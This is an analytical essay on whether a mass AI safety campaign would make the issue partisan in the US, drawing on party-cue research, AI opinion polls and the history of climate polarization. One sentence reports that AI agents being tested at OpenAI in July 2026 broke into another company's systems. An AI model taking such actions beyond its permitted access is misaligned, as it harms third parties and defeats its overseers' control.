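# Would a Mass Movement Make AI Safety a Partisan Issue?

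## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. The work consists of technical research and political advocacy. Advocates ask governments to place duties on the companies that build the most capable systems. In the United States, some advocates want to build a large public following, while others fear that a public campaign would tie the cause to either the Democrats or the Republicans and turn the other party against it for years.

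The requests range from safety rules to outright bans. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat in line to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before a company releases a model, and mandatory reports when something goes wrong, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Other proposals would make developers pay for harm their systems cause. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has introduced one such bill, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, wants an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides which medicines Americans may buy. The most restrictive proposals are a pause in the development of advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human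 abilities. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for both in the week of the November 2026 elections.

People who resist these requests also want to avoid a catastrophe, but they argue that binding rules would slow an industry that creates American jobs and that China would gain from the delay. Some would accept narrow security measures but oppose a general regulator.

### Private persuasion or a mass base

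For most of the AI safety field's history, its members tried to persuade officials and executives directly, by taking jobs in AI companies, government offices and think tanks and arguing for caution from there. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, attributes this approach to a belief that a small group of very clever people could solve the problem and should do it quietly. The political aim of such work is usually elite bipartisan consensus, meaning agreement between the two parties' leaders and policy experts, reached without mass pressure.

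Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the British government's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its act. Officials who grant something in private can take it back with little political risk if few voters notice.

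This is the case for a mass base, a large organised public following that can reward or punish politicians over an issue. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety and warns that the time left to slow AI down is probably short. Some money has already gone into reaching the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described sponsored social media posts, partnerships with online stars, and an eight-week fellowship whose members had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. Crowds remain small. Hundreds of people joined Pause AI UK's march through London in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

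The fear that AI safety would become a partisan issue already appeared in *X-risk dollars → Andrew Yang?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about whether people worried about AI should give money to Andrew Yang, who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. One participant thought the most likely bad outcome was that people would come to see AI safety as another standard quarrel between Republicans and Democrats. A recent essay, *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, makes a related point with the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid that may hit the Earth. Between television appearances, she posts constantly about zoning reform, and her audience begins to see the asteroid as a political issue.

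People trying to build a mass movement also fear that AI safety will become partisan. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in the United States and that his movement must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". He thinks careful bipartisan messaging can do this. Others, such as Leicht in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubt that a mass movement suits AI safety at all.

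### Five terms

Much of the dispute runs together things that polls and historians can tell apart.

**Salience** is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A voter may favour safety tests for AI without considering them when deciding how to vote.

**Politicization** happens when an issue becomes a subject of open political conflict, whether or not the conflict follows party lines. If Democrats and Republicans in a county join to fight a company over a data centre, they have politicized the data centre without dividing by party.

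**Partisan polarization** occurs when the two parties' politicians or voters move towards opposite positions on an issue. Politicians can polarize while voters' positions stay the same.

**The partisan gap** is the difference, in percentage points, between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same question. Its size depends heavily on the question asked. In an NBC News exit poll from the 2026 elections, reported by MeriTalk, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is a 26-point gap in salience, and it doesn't show whether the two groups want different laws. The question also asked about AI and data centres together, so some respondents may have had electricity bills in mind.

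**Issue ownership** is a lasting public belief that one party cares more about an issue or handles it better. For example, American voters trust Republicans more on national security and crime, and Democrats more on education and the environment (Egan, *Partisan Priorities*, 2013). Egan finds that a party in power passes more laws and spends more money on the issues it owns, but does not perform better on them or offer more popular policies. Pollsters usually measure ownership by asking people which party they trust to handle the issue better (Egan, *The Meaning and Measure of Issue Ownership*, 2013).

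Answers to that question are hard to interpret because voters' judgements of competence depend largely on which party they already prefer, as van der Brug (2017) points out in *Issue Ownership*. A poll in which Democrats trust Democrats on AI therefore shows very little. The answers of independents are more informative, as is a party's lead on AI compared with its lead on other subjects. Van der Brug also separates a reputation for competence from a reputation for commitment. A party can look more worried about AI than its rival without looking more able to deal with it. He describes issue ownership as fluid in general but apparently more stable in the American two-party system, so a partisan label that AI safety acquired there might last.

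A party can own an issue without the parties being polarized over it. Political scientists distinguish issues on which the parties want different things from issues on which everyone shares the goal and the parties compete to look more capable. Van der Brug argues that the line is hard to draw because agreement tends to fade as the question becomes more concrete. Everyone wants a clean environment, for example, but people disagree about how much economic growth to give up for it. AI safety is similar. No candidate campaigns for loss of human control, but candidates can disagree sharply about a licence that delays a product by a year. One party could still come to own AI safety while the other sought much the same protections.

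The figures in this table are invented. They stand for the share of each party's voters who say the government should require safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI system.

| Invented poll | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 55% | 51% | 4 points |
| Year 3 | 74% | 70% | 4 points |
| Year 5 | 85% | 58% | 27 points |
| Year 7 | 85% | 38% | 47 points |

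Between years 1 and 3, concern rises by 19 points in both parties, so the gap between them stays the same. By year 5 the gap is wide, and a newspaper could truthfully report that AI safety divides the parties, although most Republicans still want the tests. The party majorities are on opposite sides only in year 7. A Republican senator faces quite different pressures in the last two rows, which the size of the gap alone would not show. The rows also don't measure salience, so the 58 per cent in year 5 might care a great deal or hardly at all.

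### The argument, premise by premise

The case against a mass campaign is a chain of cause and effect.

1. A mass campaign raises the salience of AI safety.
2. Higher salience draws in party leaders who previously had little reason to take a position.
3. The leaders take opposite sides.
4. Voters follow the leaders of their own party.
5. The party opposed to AI safety then blocks new safeguards, or repeals existing ones, for years.

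The conclusion that the campaign leaves its own cause worse off depends on all five premises. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is then about a third.

Surveys that ask people to name the country's most important problems, repeated before and after a campaign, can help test the claim about salience. Comparing places the campaign reached with places it did not is better, because events other than protests also draw attention to AI. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face, and a rise in concern that summer could owe more to the break-in than to any protest. Protest can draw attention to an issue, though. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab, a British research group, credits Insulate Britain's road blockades with greatly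 raising the profile of home insulation, even though the public disliked the blockades.

The next step in the argument is that salience draws in party leaders. Researchers can partly test this by using the dates of speeches, party platforms, campaign advertisements and bills to check whether leaders took up AI before or after public attention rose. If leaders took it up first, the public may have been responding to them, rather than the other way around as the argument assumes.

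The step from attention to opposition looks the least automatic. Leaders who notice that voters care about an issue may compete to do more about it. Votes in Congress and state legislatures, along with the sponsors of each bill, would show which happened. Children's safety online attracts strong public feeling, yet National Law Review places it among the AI-related measures with the best odds in the new Congress because members of both parties support it. For the argument to hold, there must be a reason AI safety would become partisan, as climate change did, when children's online safety has not. One possible reason is that rules on the most advanced systems impose costs on a large industry with money to spend on politics, and they touch an old disagreement about how far the federal government should regulate business.

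Evidence that voters follow leaders comes mainly from experiments. Researchers tell a randomly chosen group of respondents where a party's leader stands, tell the others nothing, and compare the answers. The leader's stance is an elite cue, a signal about which position the party's supporters should take. Cue-taking means adopting or rejecting a position because of who holds it. Surveying the same people over several years can show whether the effect lasts outside the experiment, and whether people changed their opinion to fit their party or switched parties to fit their opinion.

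The last premise depends on how American laws are made. A bill must pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end a filibuster, the use of prolonged debate to hold up a bill. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 while the Republican Donald Trump remained president. In *AI After The Midterms* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker expects the new Congress to be able to investigate, fund and delay, but probably not to enact a different AI policy without his signature. A party that turned against AI safety could therefore stop most new statutes with only the White House or 41 senators.

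The same obstacles protect a statute once it passes, because repealing it would generally take 60 votes too. Executive orders lack this protection, since a president can revoke a predecessor's orders alone. The claim that a hostile party could block new safeguards is therefore much stronger than the claim that it could repeal existing ones, except where those rest on executive orders or voluntary agreements. The history of issues that have already polarized would show how long blocking tends to last and which measures pass anyway, since even a hostile party usually accepts some. The harm from blocking depends on how much government action safety requires. An advocate who would settle for audits and incident reports can tolerate considerable opposition, but one who thinks only a long pause is enough cannot, although quiet talks with officials may not secure a pause either.

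### Compared with what?

Even if all five premises are true, the campaign could still do no damage if AI safety was going to polarize anyway. Other forces are pushing it toward polarization. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates), with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour AI development and oppose those who do not. Trump has said he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", and politicians can respond to statements like his with or without a mass movement.

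The cost to assign to a campaign is therefore a difference:

*added risk = chance of polarization with the campaign − chance of polarization without it*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI safety has a 60 per cent chance of polarizing within five years if advocates campaign to build a mass base, and 45 per cent if they do not. The campaign adds 15 points of risk, so a critic who attributes all 60 to it overstates its effect fourfold. If the chance without a campaign were only 10 per cent, the campaign would add 50 points, and the critic would be nearly right.

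Suppose that a strong federal safety law has a 30 per cent chance of passing if the issue stays unpolarized and a 10 per cent chance if it polarizes. If a campaign raises the risk of polarization by 15 points, it lowers the law's overall chance by 3 points (0.15 × 20). The campaign is then worth running if public pressure raises that chance by more than 3 points in other ways. With the lower baseline, public pressure would have to raise it by more than 10 points (0.50 × 20). Some advocates would dispute the assumption that polarization lowers the law's chance. They say that a party that adopts a cause also works for it, and that a proposal with mild approval everywhere is easy to neglect.

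The added risk can also be negative. A campaign that recruited churches, unions and veterans' groups early might give politicians in both parties a reason to stay on the same side, making polarization less likely than it would have been without a campaign. Observers will see only what happens with a campaign or what happens without one. They have to estimate the other outcome by looking at issues that polarized without a mass campaign and at campaigns that grew large and kept supporters in both parties.

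## How party leaders' signals change voters' opinions

If party leaders took opposite sides on AI safety, the damage would depend on how far their supporters followed them. Political scientists have studied this for decades, mostly on subjects like health care, immigration and taxes. They agree that leaders can change their supporters' opinions, but disagree about how much, and about whether voters still respond to arguments once leaders take opposite sides.

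### Zaller's receive-accept-sample model

The best-known account is *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the American political scientist John Zaller. Zaller started from the fact that people often give a different answer when a pollster repeats a question a few months later. He concluded that most people hold a loose collection of reasons for and against, which he called considerations, and put together an answer from them when asked, rather than reporting a finished opinion.

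A message changes opinion in three steps. A person first has to *receive* it, by coming across it and understanding it. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages than people who don't. The person then *accepts* or rejects the message. People resist messages that clash with their political outlook, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, and party cues supply that knowledge. A Republican who hears an argument for AI audits without knowing it comes from a Democratic campaign has no partisan reason to reject it. Finally, when a pollster calls, the person *samples* from the considerations that come to mind, which tend to be recent ones.

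Following politics closely exposes people to more messages from party leaders and makes them better at rejecting the other side's. When leaders of both parties support a policy, attentive voters have little to reject, so those in both parties end up the most supportive. When leaders split, attentive voters hear both sides' messages but mostly accept their own side's, so they diverge first and furthest. Inattentive voters hear little of the dispute and hardly change their views.

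Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders in both parties backed the war, more politically aware people were more likely to support it, whether they were liberal or conservative. By 1970 the leaders had divided, and the most aware liberals and conservatives were far apart in their support for the war.

As an invented example, suppose every voter starts with six considerations about compulsory safety tests for AI, four in favour and two against. A voter who is polled answers according to one of these, chosen at random, so 67 per cent of answers favour the tests. Over the next year, each party's leaders send ten messages. Attentive voters receive eight of every ten, and inattentive voters receive two.

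If both parties' leaders favour the tests, all twenty messages are favourable. Suppose voters accept half of what they hear. Attentive voters then add eight favourable considerations and inattentive voters add two.

Now suppose Democratic leaders favour the tests and Republican leaders oppose them. Attentive voters accept 90 per cent of the messages from their own leaders and 10 per cent of those from the other side. Inattentive voters often can't tell who is speaking, so they accept 60 per cent of their own side's messages and 40 per cent of the other side's. An attentive Republican adds, on average, 0.8 considerations in favour and 7.2 against. She then has 4.8 favourable considerations out of 14, or 34 per cent.

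| Invented example: share favouring tests | Leaders agree | Leaders split |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive Democrats | 86% | 80% |
| Attentive Republicans | 86% | 34% |
| Inattentive Democrats | 75% | 65% |
| Inattentive Republicans | 75% | 60% |

After the split, the partisan gap is 46 points among attentive voters and 5 points among inattentive ones. If a fifth of each party's voters are attentive, a poll of everyone would show a gap of only about 13 points. A pollster looking for early signs of polarization over AI should therefore report attentive voters' answers separately. Politicians may notice the split before it shows in national averages, because attentive voters are more likely to vote in primaries and contact their representatives.

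Party leaders usually endorse a policy and argue for it at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the endorsement or the argument changed voters' opinions. Experiments can separate the two effects.

### Party labels and policy details

John Bullock separated the effects of policy content and party positions in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). His participants read a news-style article about a proposed change to publicly funded health care. Bullock varied whether the proposal leaned liberal or conservative and, independently, which party's legislators backed it, so some Democrats read about a conservative plan with Democratic support. When participants had a fair description of the policy, its content affected them at least as much as the party's position did. The party labels also did not make people think less about the policy. But Bullock notes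 that people rarely know even a little about the policies they have opinions on, so most voters are less informed than his participants were.

For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope surveyed about 1,300 Americans shortly after Donald Trump took office. Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on several issues, including the minimum wage, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either position to him. They told some respondents that Trump supported the liberal policy, told others that he supported the conservative one, and told a control group nothing about his views. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump held. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and people who called themselves conservatives.

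Barber and Pope conclude that for many voters loyalty to the group matters more than ideological principle. Their design depended on a Republican president with an unusual record, so it provides little evidence about whether Democrats would behave differently. Other experiments suggest that voters in both parties commonly take cues from their leaders.

The amount of information people received can explain the two studies' different results. Bullock's readers had a description of the policy, while Barber and Pope's respondents had only a short policy statement and a politician's name. Most voters would learn about a federal AI bill much as Barber and Pope's respondents did, from a sentence or two in the news that mentions a politician.

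### Signals from the opposing party

A leader can also change the opinions of people who dislike him. Stephen Nicholson tested this during the 2008 presidential campaign and published the results in *Polarizing Cues* (2012). He told some respondents that John McCain, the Republican candidate, supported a proposal on home foreclosures or immigration, told others that Barack Obama, the Democratic candidate, did, and gave others no name. An endorsement from a person's own candidate did not raise support, but one from the opposing candidate lowered it. Similarly, President George W. Bush's endorsement lowered support among Democrats without raising it among Republicans. Party labels alone did not polarize people the way politicians' names did.

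Nicholson's finding about people's own leaders conflicts with Barber and Pope's, possibly because voters late in a presidential campaign already knew or had guessed where their candidate stood and so learned nothing new from the endorsement.

More recent studies find that a party's position shifts opinion among both its own supporters and the other party's. In *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, Coppock (2025) reanalysed experiments from a book on partisanship and found that a party's support for a policy raised approval among its own supporters and lowered it among the other party's. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments on a hypothetical American trade agreement and found that support fell when a respondent's own party opposed the deal or the other party backed it.

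Anthony Fowler and William Howell reached a more surprising result, in which people moved towards the other party's leader. Hertz (2021), in *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?*, repeated their experiment with 1,210 Democrats and Republicans. He told each respondent what federal minimum wage Nancy Pelosi, then the leading Democrat in the House, and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, supposedly preferred. He varied the two figures at random and then asked respondents for their own. The result for both parties together was roughly:

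*preferred wage = starting point + 0.22 × own leader's wage + 0.22 × other leader's wage*

Democrats and Republicans started from different preferred minimum wages. If a Democrat learned that McConnell wanted $15 an hour instead of $12.50, her own preferred wage rose by about 55 cents (0.22 × $2.50), and the same news about Pelosi would have raised it by the same amount. When Republicans were analyzed separately, their preferred wage moved 29 cents for each dollar of change in Pelosi's position, and McConnell's position had no statistically clear effect on them.

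The pattern was weaker on other subjects. Hertz found no significant effects on national security spending or infrastructure until he removed extreme answers, which made up almost a fifth of the responses. After that, people moved towards both leaders on infrastructure but only towards their own party's leader on national security. He published the replication on his personal website, without peer review.

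The question format may explain part of the disagreement with Nicholson. When people have to name a number, any number they have just read can pull their answer towards it, whoever it came from. They can also use a leader's figure to judge what is reasonable. A yes-or-no question about "Obama's bill" gives them no number to use and makes the choice look like taking sides. If the same holds for AI, a dispute over the size of a fine or the number of required tests might divide voters less than a vote for or against a bill that people associate with one politician.

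### Whether arguments survive a split

If Republican or Democratic leaders came out against AI safety rules, advocates could still make arguments to that party's voters, but researchers disagree about how much those arguments would change their minds.

*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus, reports two experiments, one on oil drilling and one on immigration. Participants saw strong or weak arguments on each side, with either no party endorsements or endorsements from parties that were close together or sharply polarized. When participants believed the parties were polarized, they followed their own party more and paid less attention to the quality of the arguments. They were also more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

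In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found that persuasive messages worked about as well when people also learned that their party's leader disagreed. They tested 48 messages on 24 current issues with 4,531 people, collecting 22,499 answers. Some participants read a message, some learned that Donald Trump or Joe Biden, whichever led their party, held the opposite view, and some received both. The leader's position often changed people's opinions more than the message did.

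In other words, the effects added up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument raises Republican support for AI audits by 4 points and a Republican leader's opposition lowers it by 6. Among Republicans who encounter both, support falls by 2 points instead of the 6 it would have fallen without the argument, so a campaign can help even when support declines.

Tappin and colleagues studied many more issues than Druckman and colleagues did, so their result is less likely to depend on an unusual topic. But they told participants only where their leader stood, while Druckman and colleagues also told participants how far apart the parties were. Voters would know that too in a long public fight.

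Voters' response to an argument may depend on who makes it. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes an experiment in which participants read about a novel vaccine. Some read neutral information, some read misinformation, and others read the misinformation followed by a correction that the researchers attributed to either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people in both parties see the vaccine as more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. The correction reduced that fear only when it was attributed to leaders of the reader's own party, and did so about equally for Democrats and Republicans.

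Together with the result from Tappin and colleagues, this suggests that an argument is more likely to remain persuasive when a voter's own leaders disagree with it than when the opposing party's leaders deliver it. The preprint also attributes much of the actual partisan gap over vaccines to the accumulated effect of leaders' messages. Showing people a message once in a survey cannot establish that, though the equal responses in both parties count against the idea that one party's voters simply handle evidence worse.

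### Effects that last and effects outside surveys

Most of these experiments measured opinion within minutes of the cue. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a survey experiment* measured it again later in the same people. Some American respondents were told where Obama and Trump stood on five subjects, including foreign aid, online sales tax and whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. This moved their opinions towards their own party by 0.27 standard deviations at first and by 0.13, about half as much, at the follow-up. If opinions follow a bell curve, an average person would have moved to about the 61st percentile of the group that wasn't told the leaders' positions, and to about the 55th by the follow-up.

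The first estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.38, and the second from 0.05 to 0.20. On the foreign aid question, 63 of the 435 people who had seen no cue dropped out, compared with 29 of the 430 who had seen one, but removing that question hardly changed the results. Real leaders also repeat themselves. A president who attacks AI regulation every week renews the effect before it fades, though opponents who reply every week may offset some of it.

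For *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), David Broockman and Daniel Butler ran a field experiment in which state legislators sent their own constituents official letters, with contents that the researchers varied at random. Constituents often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little justification for it. Constituents who had previously opposed a position did not think worse of their legislator for taking it. This suggests that a politician with no record on AI can pick a side without losing much support from voters.

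In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times, to see whether voters' opinions or party loyalties changed first during election campaigns. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed investing some of the money from Social Security, the American public pension program, in the stock market. As voters learned where Bush and his opponent Al Gore stood, many changed their view to match the candidate they already preferred, while few changed candidates. Lenz found a similar pattern in most of the cases he examined.

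He also found that voters do judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy. So it could matter a lot whether voters treat AI as a matter of policy or of performance. They may copy their leader's view on licensing AI and still punish that leader for an AI disaster.

Perhaps the strongest evidence for party influence comes from Denmark. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard interviewed the same voters five times over a period in which a major party suddenly reversed its position on two welfare programmes, unemployment benefits and early retirement. The party's supporters immediately moved substantially towards the new position, including those who had previously opposed it. Both programmes were familiar and affected people's incomes, so these voters were not following the party because they knew little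 about the issue. Because the interviews took place just before and just after each reversal, it is also hard to argue that the party was following its voters.

### Party cues and AI policy

Searches found no published experiment that told participants where party leaders stand on an AI policy and then measured the participants' opinions of it. The closest study is Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws.

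The researchers asked each respondent to imagine that a candidate in their district supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. They randomly assigned the policy and whether the candidate was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked whether the candidate's position would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for them. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump voters and people who had voted for Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who favoured limiting state regulation, but Republican-leaning voters in Michigan and Louisiana were markedly less willing to support them.

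This measures how a policy affects support for a candidate, whereas a cue experiment would test the reverse. It also relies on people's predictions of their own votes, which Toscano and Stone themselves advise treating with caution. Few voters in Lenz's panels changed candidates over policy during real campaigns, which is another reason for caution.

Respondents to the same survey rated statements about AI without learning who had made them. Sixty per cent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must exercise moral judgement, and 44 per cent agreed with one by Senator Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. A full cue experiment would also have shown the names to a second group, to measure how much support Hawley's statement gains among Republicans and loses among Democrats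 when they know it is his.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes another related experiment. Some respondents learned about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones, and then they answered questions about AI regulation. In one sample of 1,477 people, about 41 per cent wanted to stop the development and use of powerful AI for the time being. The experiment gave respondents information about candidates' behaviour, so it cannot show whether voters adopt their party's position on AI rules.

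Political labels can also attach to AI products. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources. The strongest warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Trump or Pelosi, whichever belonged to the opposing party, reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Without a warning, 34 per cent of participants fully reversed their view, compared with 22 per cent after the strongest one. Those who saw the strongest warning also wrote longer and more argumentative replies. As in the vaccine experiment, a partisan source weakened the message, but this study tested trust in a chatbot, not support for AI rules.

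Most other research on party and AI opinion is correlational, so it can show that Democrats and Republicans differ but not that their leaders caused the difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans about AI moderation, the deliberate adjustment of what AI systems produce. People in both countries gave the most support to accuracy and safety and less to correcting bias or promoting an ideal of society. Among Americans, political ideology mattered more for that last goal. This fits the idea that safety divides people less than social values do, though the survey didn't test how people respond when leaders disagree about safety.

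*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada, in which beliefs about AI's economic effects lined up with party preference. The researchers think politicians could exploit these differences, but a single survey can't show whether party leaders' signals caused them. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Its author suggests that people may favour powerful technology more when their own party governs. Signals from the incoming administration could also explain the shift, as could unrelated events that winter.

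The effect of a party cue can easily be mistaken for voters' opinion of a policy, as in an advocacy poll by Demand Progress (2025). The poll told Democrats that a bill to prevent states from regulating AI came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, then asked how they would feel if their own Democratic representative supported it. Everyone who answered that question had read Trump's name, so their answers cannot be used to separate dislike of the bill from dislike of Trump.

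### When voters follow and when they don't

In Zaller's model, the most attentive partisans diverge first, but Barber and Pope found the largest effects among people who knew little about politics. The results differ because Barber and Pope's experiment delivered the signal to attentive and inattentive people alike. In ordinary life, attentive people hear a signal first and may have absorbed it before researchers study them. Inattentive people would respond to the signal but often don't hear it. A loud national dispute over AI could therefore polarize people who wouldn't hear about a quiet one in Congress.

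A clear signal also has more effect than a mixed one. Suppose that Republican leaders in the invented example above divide evenly, with five messages for safety tests and five against. Attentive Republicans accept 90 per cent of their own leaders' messages on each side. Their support then settles at 60 per cent instead of 34, and the gap between attentive voters of the two parties falls from 46 points to 23. Even a sizeable minority of dissenting leaders can therefore slow polarization. Voters may also discount a clear signal if they distrust the reasons behind it. In three experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, people followed their party less after learning that lobbyists and donors had influenced its position.

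Strong prior opinions give voters only limited protection against party cues. In the model, people with firm views move less because they start further from neutral and have more considerations to weigh against a new cue. But the Danish voters had prior opinions about their welfare benefits, and many still changed those opinions when their party changed its position.

The evidence that personal experience protects opinions from party cues is even weaker. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented AI regulations. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage. That preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or expected it to affect them personally, while left-right ideology made no difference. These opinions seem to rest on something other than party,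 but the experiment included no party cues, so it could not test whether such cues would change them.

Republicans and Democrats reported nearly identical levels of concern about AI in late 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Many people have direct reasons for their concern, such as their jobs or their children's use of chatbots, but few know the contents of any AI bill. So a party leader would probably find it much easier to turn supporters against a particular licensing proposal than to persuade them to stop worrying about AI.

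## How climate change came to divide the parties

People who fear that AI safety will become partisan usually have climate change in mind. In 1997 Republicans were as likely as Democrats to believe that global warming had begun, but in 2026 the two groups were 54 points apart. Whether this split counts against a mass campaign for AI safety depends on what caused it and whether a mass climate movement existed when it happened.

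### From the Clean Air Act to cap and trade

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988, when congressional hearings brought it to wide public attention. Large majorities in both parties still voted for environmental laws. George H. W. Bush, the Republican who won that year's presidential election, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1990, 89 senators voted for a bill to strengthen the Clean Air Act, and the House passed it 401–25. Guber (2017) notes in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that Mitch McConnell voted for the bill and Jim Inhofe cosponsored it. McConnell later led Senate Republicans against limits on carbon pollution, and in 2015 Inhofe threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

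Politicians were already dividing by party on the environment in general. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* finds that party affiliation has mattered more and more in politicians' environmental scores since the late 1970s. But Guber (2013) reports in *A Cooling Climate for Change?* that for many years researchers found that party only weakly predicted voters' environmental concern.

Organized conservative opposition to climate policy grew after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which raised the prospect of international environmental rules. Conservative foundations and think tanks saw such rules as a threat to individual freedom and free markets, and they gained allies in Congress when Republicans won the House in 1994.

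Doubts about the Kyoto Protocol, the December 1997 treaty that set binding limits on rich countries' emissions, crossed party lines at first. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. That autumn, President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore promoted a treaty, while conservatives attacked its cost and the science behind it. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed the public before and after this debate. The average answer hardly changed, but the first signs of a partisan divide appeared as people followed the leaders they trusted.

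President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, and by 2002 consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters. Other Republicans still wanted action. In 2003 Senator John McCain cosponsored a bill for cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. McCain supported cap and trade again when he ran for president in 2008. The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax?* (2016) describes his position and Barack Obama's as nearly identical. Jaffe (2018) also says that leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed as late as 2008.

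This agreement broke down during Obama's first term. In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour, and the Senate never voted on it. When Mitt Romney, the next Republican presidential candidate, said he accepted the basic science, he was warned that this was political suicide. His party's 2012 platform mentioned climate change only in criticising Obama's security strategy for giving it too much emphasis.

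### The gap in Gallup's polls

Since 1997 Gallup has asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the share who said they had already begun. The figures for 1997 and 2008 come from Dunlap's *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (2008), and those for 2001 and 2010 come from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011). The last two rows come from Gallup's *A Steady Six in 10 Say Global Warming's Effects Have Begun* and *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

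| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 point, with Republicans higher |
| 2001 | about 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2023 | 85% | about 33% | about 52 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

The gap widened by about three points a year until 2010, and by less than one point a year after that. Most of the widening came from Democrats, whose figure rose by 36 points between 1997 and 2026 while the Republican figure fell by 19. An explanation of why Republicans rejected climate science would therefore cover only about a third of the change on this question.

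Republicans have moved further than Democrats on whether global warming is caused mainly by human activity. Between 2001 and 2026, the share of Republicans who blamed mainly human activity fell by 24 points, from 52 to 28 per cent, while the share of Democrats who did so rose by 18 points, from 72 to 90 per cent.

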